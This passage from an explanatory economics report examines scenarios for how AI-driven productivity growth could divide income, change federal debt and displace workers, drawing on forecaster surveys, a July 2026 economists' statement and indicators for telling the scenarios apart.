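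| Job losses | 0.5 points | 16% | Unemployment up 1 point, participation in the labor force down 1 point | The top fifth, as pay and capital income | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 35% | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Businesses outside farming make up about three quarters of the economy, so an extra 0.5 points in their annual TFP growth adds about 0.38 points a year to GDP growth. That alone would make GDP 12 percent larger after 30 years, and extra investment brings the figure to 16 percent.

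How the extra 16 percent affects a household depends on the scenario. Suppose the top fifth start with 52.4 percent of all income, as in the Census figures. In the rising-tide scenario, everyone ends up with 16 percent more than they would have had without the extra growth. In the rising-inequality scenario, the top fifth get 31 percent more and nobody else gains. In the capital-wins scenario, the top fifth get 67 percent more, the incomes of other people who keep their jobs don't change, and people who lose their jobs are worse off.

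GDP is the same with and without job losses only because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up for the lost labor, for example by working longer hours. They also don't count the extra benefits that unemployed people would claim, so the 49-point figure for the job-loss scenario is probably too optimistic.

They acknowledge leaving out some milder possibilities. AI could have little effect, or it could raise productivity most for people outside the top fifth. People could also take much of the gain as free time.

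### Why unequal growth helps the budget more

CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in three decades. Growth that widens inequality reduces the debt by more than growth that raises all incomes together, because the top fifth pay about 5 cents more federal tax on each dollar than the average household. The government loses some of that extra revenue because fewer low-income people earn enough to leave public health insurance.

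This is compatible with the estimate that the government loses 10 to 15 cents when a dollar moves from workers to owners, because the rising-inequality scenario changes who receives the extra income but keeps the usual mixture of pay and capital income. In the capital-wins scenario, all the extra income is capital income, which Dynan and colleagues assume the government taxes at 15 percent. The government therefore collects 15 cents per dollar instead of the 25.9 cents it would collect from the same people's mixed income. The difference of 10.9 cents is within the 10-to-15-cent range. That is why twice as much extra growth reduces the debt by the same 49 points. If the top fifth received the gains as both pay and capital income, the debt would be 94 points lower.

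The 15 percent rate is a rough guess. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the new capital income only compensates investors for the use of their money and is taxed at about 10 percent. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits and is taxed at about 28 percent, because the company pays 21 percent and its shareholders pay about 9 percent of what remains. The average is 19 percent, which they lower to 15 to allow for tax evasion. If AI produced mostly monopoly profits and owners did not evade the tax, the rate would be close to 28 percent, and the government would lose nothing from the shift to capital.

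They also leave out the tax revenue the government loses when displaced workers' pay becomes capital income, partly because those workers may be low-paid. That reason is doubtful for AI, since the people most exposed to it so far earn more than average.

Even in the rising-tide scenario, the budget improves mainly because some people don't share fully in the growth. Of the 39 points, 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP. Social Security pensions, for example, rise with prices after people retire, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. Spending that Congress approves each year, such as defense, education and research, shrinks from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Congress has kept this spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, so Dynan and colleagues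 warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

### What economists and AI experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each participant about eight hours. Participants gave overall forecasts and also estimated what would happen if AI progress was "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI could do most mental and physical tasks better than people. Economists on average gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance.

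| Median forecast for the United States in 2050 | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labor's share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
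| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |

If AI progress is rapid, AI experts expect much faster growth than economists do, but a lower median income. The economists also expect the typical household to get much less than a proportional share of the extra growth. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' growth forecasts imply a 2050 GDP of $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion overall, a difference of 25 percent. Median household income differs by only 7 percent. The economists' expectations therefore fall somewhere between the rising-tide and rising-inequality scenarios.

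The participating economists were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location. Participants also saw historical data, which may have kept their forecasts close to past values.

The economists' forecast that labor's share would fall by 1.2 points between 2025 and 2030 already looks too cautious. The share measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics has fallen 1.8 points since early 2025, though AI didn't necessarily cause that.

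Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 by source. About 16 percent came from economists who expected different growth from the same level of AI, and 0.3 percent came from disagreement over how capable AI would be. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The rapid scenario combined progress in robots with progress in mental work, so some economists may have pictured different technologies. Even so, better forecasts of AI's abilities would apparently resolve little of the disagreement.

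AI developers and the public disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how it would affect unemployment. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that more than half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

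Other surveys show more agreement about growth than about jobs. The *Financial Times* asked 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States about the next ten years, and 54 percent expected many or nearly all of the G20 group of large economies to get significant growth from AI. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) cautions that widespread growth doesn't mean countries will share the gains equally. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three expected an increase.

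### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

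The "almost everyone" in Todd's title is a slight overstatement. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The forecasters were also fairly close on two other tests, though they underestimated progress in hacking by 20 percentage points.

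Forecasts of the whole economy have been more accurate than forecasts of AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Carollo and colleagues found only small ones. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI developers' revenue therefore grew quickly before economists could find much effect on total output. Eighteen months is too short to test forecasts for 2050, and accurate GDP forecasts are weak evidence of skill at predicting inequality.

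### The July 2026 statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology executives published a short statement, *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, and 16 Nobel laureates signed it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). *We Must Act Now* warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It also mentions possible "major gains in living standards" (Wong, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’*). It asks economists, governments and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

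The signers agree that governments should prepare, but their expectations differ widely. Korinek's scenarios include growth of 15 percent a year by 2030. Acemoglu, who also signed, expects AI to add 1 to 1.5 percent to GDP over a decade. He told the *Washington Post*'s technology newsletter that AI's recent acceleration had surprised him. He said AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, which he thought would be hugely disruptive (Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*). But he considered it unrealistic that AI would take over 40 to 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

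Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it gave the government no principle to follow. He wants companies to design AI to help workers rather than replace them. The statement includes that general aim but doesn't specify who should get the gains or how. A more specific version would probably have lost some of the signers, who include executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

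### Why the size of the gain does not fix its division

In competitive markets, a rise in TFP can go into higher wages, a higher return on capital or both. If labor gets 60 percent of income and TFP rises 1 percent, wages could rise 1.7 percent while the cost of using capital stays the same, or wages could stay the same while capital earns 2.5 percent more. Wages could also fall 0.5 percent if capital earned 3.25 percent more. The same TFP forecast fits all of these outcomes. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.55 percent over ten years could describe AI that takes over a few tasks completely or AI that helps people do them.

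Ownership and bargaining then determine what each outcome means for households. In the invented economy of 100 units, the bottom nine tenths of people receive 70 percent of pay and 20 percent of capital income, and any gains are divided in the same proportions. If a public fund owned half of all capital and paid out its income equally, their share of gains to capital would rise to 55 percent. Bargaining can also change the division when there is no gain. The American firms that hired business graduates as chief executives sold no more than before, but their workers earned 6 percent less than workers elsewhere.

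Scenarios that reach similar GDP gains and labor shares can also differ greatly in how long they take. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, which takes about four years, labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. GDP in January 2030 is $44.4 trillion, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI (Brown 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). Total pay is therefore about $20 trillion with or without AI, and owners receive the whole 32 percent gain. In Dynan and colleagues' capital-wins scenario, which takes 30 years, GDP is 35 percent larger, and labor's share would fall from 60 to about 44 percent if total pay did not change.

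That difference matters greatly to workers, since far fewer can retire from a shrinking occupation in four years than in 30. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in their extreme scenario nearly one in five people who do mental work would be unemployed in 2030. A later rise in average income can't undo the harm that losing a job can do to workers' health. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that men with long service who lost their jobs had much higher death rates in the following year, and that a smaller increase remained two decades later.

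Governments respond to economic change, so forecasting inequality partly means forecasting policy. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists often mentioned tax and redistribution policy when they explained their forecasts of wealth inequality. They saw less than a 1 percent chance that the United States would adopt a basic income or a job guarantee by the end of 2026, but many participants thought rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely later. Among the economists, 72 percent supported retraining and 14 percent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public who supported a job guarantee. If rapid job losses led voters to demand a job guarantee, the division of income could be very different from a projection under current law.

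### Indicators that would tell the scenarios apart

Dynan and colleagues assume the same growth and the same labor share in their rising-tide, rising-inequality and job-loss scenarios. Productivity and GDP therefore can't show which of the three is happening. A falling labor share points only to their capital-wins scenario, and a steady one doesn't show that most people are gaining.

| Indicator | Rising tide | Rising inequality | Job losses | Capital wins | Latest US figures |
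|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls steeply | 52.7%, a record low |
| Median income compared with mean income | Steady | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rose between the 2022 and 2025 surveys |
| Unemployment | Steady | Steady | 1 point higher | 2 points higher | 4.1% |
| Participation in the labor force, apart from the effect of aging | Steady | Steady | 1 point lower | 4 points lower | 62% of adults, before adjusting for aging |

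The latest figures don't match any one scenario. The falling labor share looks like the beginning of the capital-wins scenario, but unemployment doesn't. The median rose relative to the mean largely because the comparison started when capital gains were at a record. Most of the fall in the labor share came before companies used AI agents widely. To connect the fall to AI, economists would need to find that the labor share fell most at the firms and in the industries that use AI heavily.

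Participation needs a similar adjustment. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 59.2 percent of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 even if AI progress was slow, mainly because the population is aging. Rapid progress lowered their forecast by another 4.2 points, almost as much as the fall in the capital-wins scenario. Participation among people aged 25 to 54 would be an earlier and clearer signal of AI's effect, because few of them are retired.

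Checking what laid-off workers earn two or three years later would help to distinguish temporary job losses from permanent ones. If most find similar work at similar pay, new jobs are replacing the old ones. If they stay out of work or earn much less, total employment could still be high because younger people have taken the new jobs, as happened after telephone companies automated their operators' jobs.

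The data that would reveal rising inequality are the slowest to arrive. Payroll records come out monthly and the labor share quarterly, but CBO's January 2026 report on household incomes only went up to 2022. That delay is a problem for policies that start automatically. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass laws now that would start helping displaced workers if unemployment stayed above a set level, or start buying shares for the public if capital's share of income rose above a set level. Neither policy would start in their rising-inequality scenario, where unemployment and capital's share stay the same while four fifths of the population gain nothing. Congress would need a third trigger, such as median income growing more slowly than GDP per person for several years.
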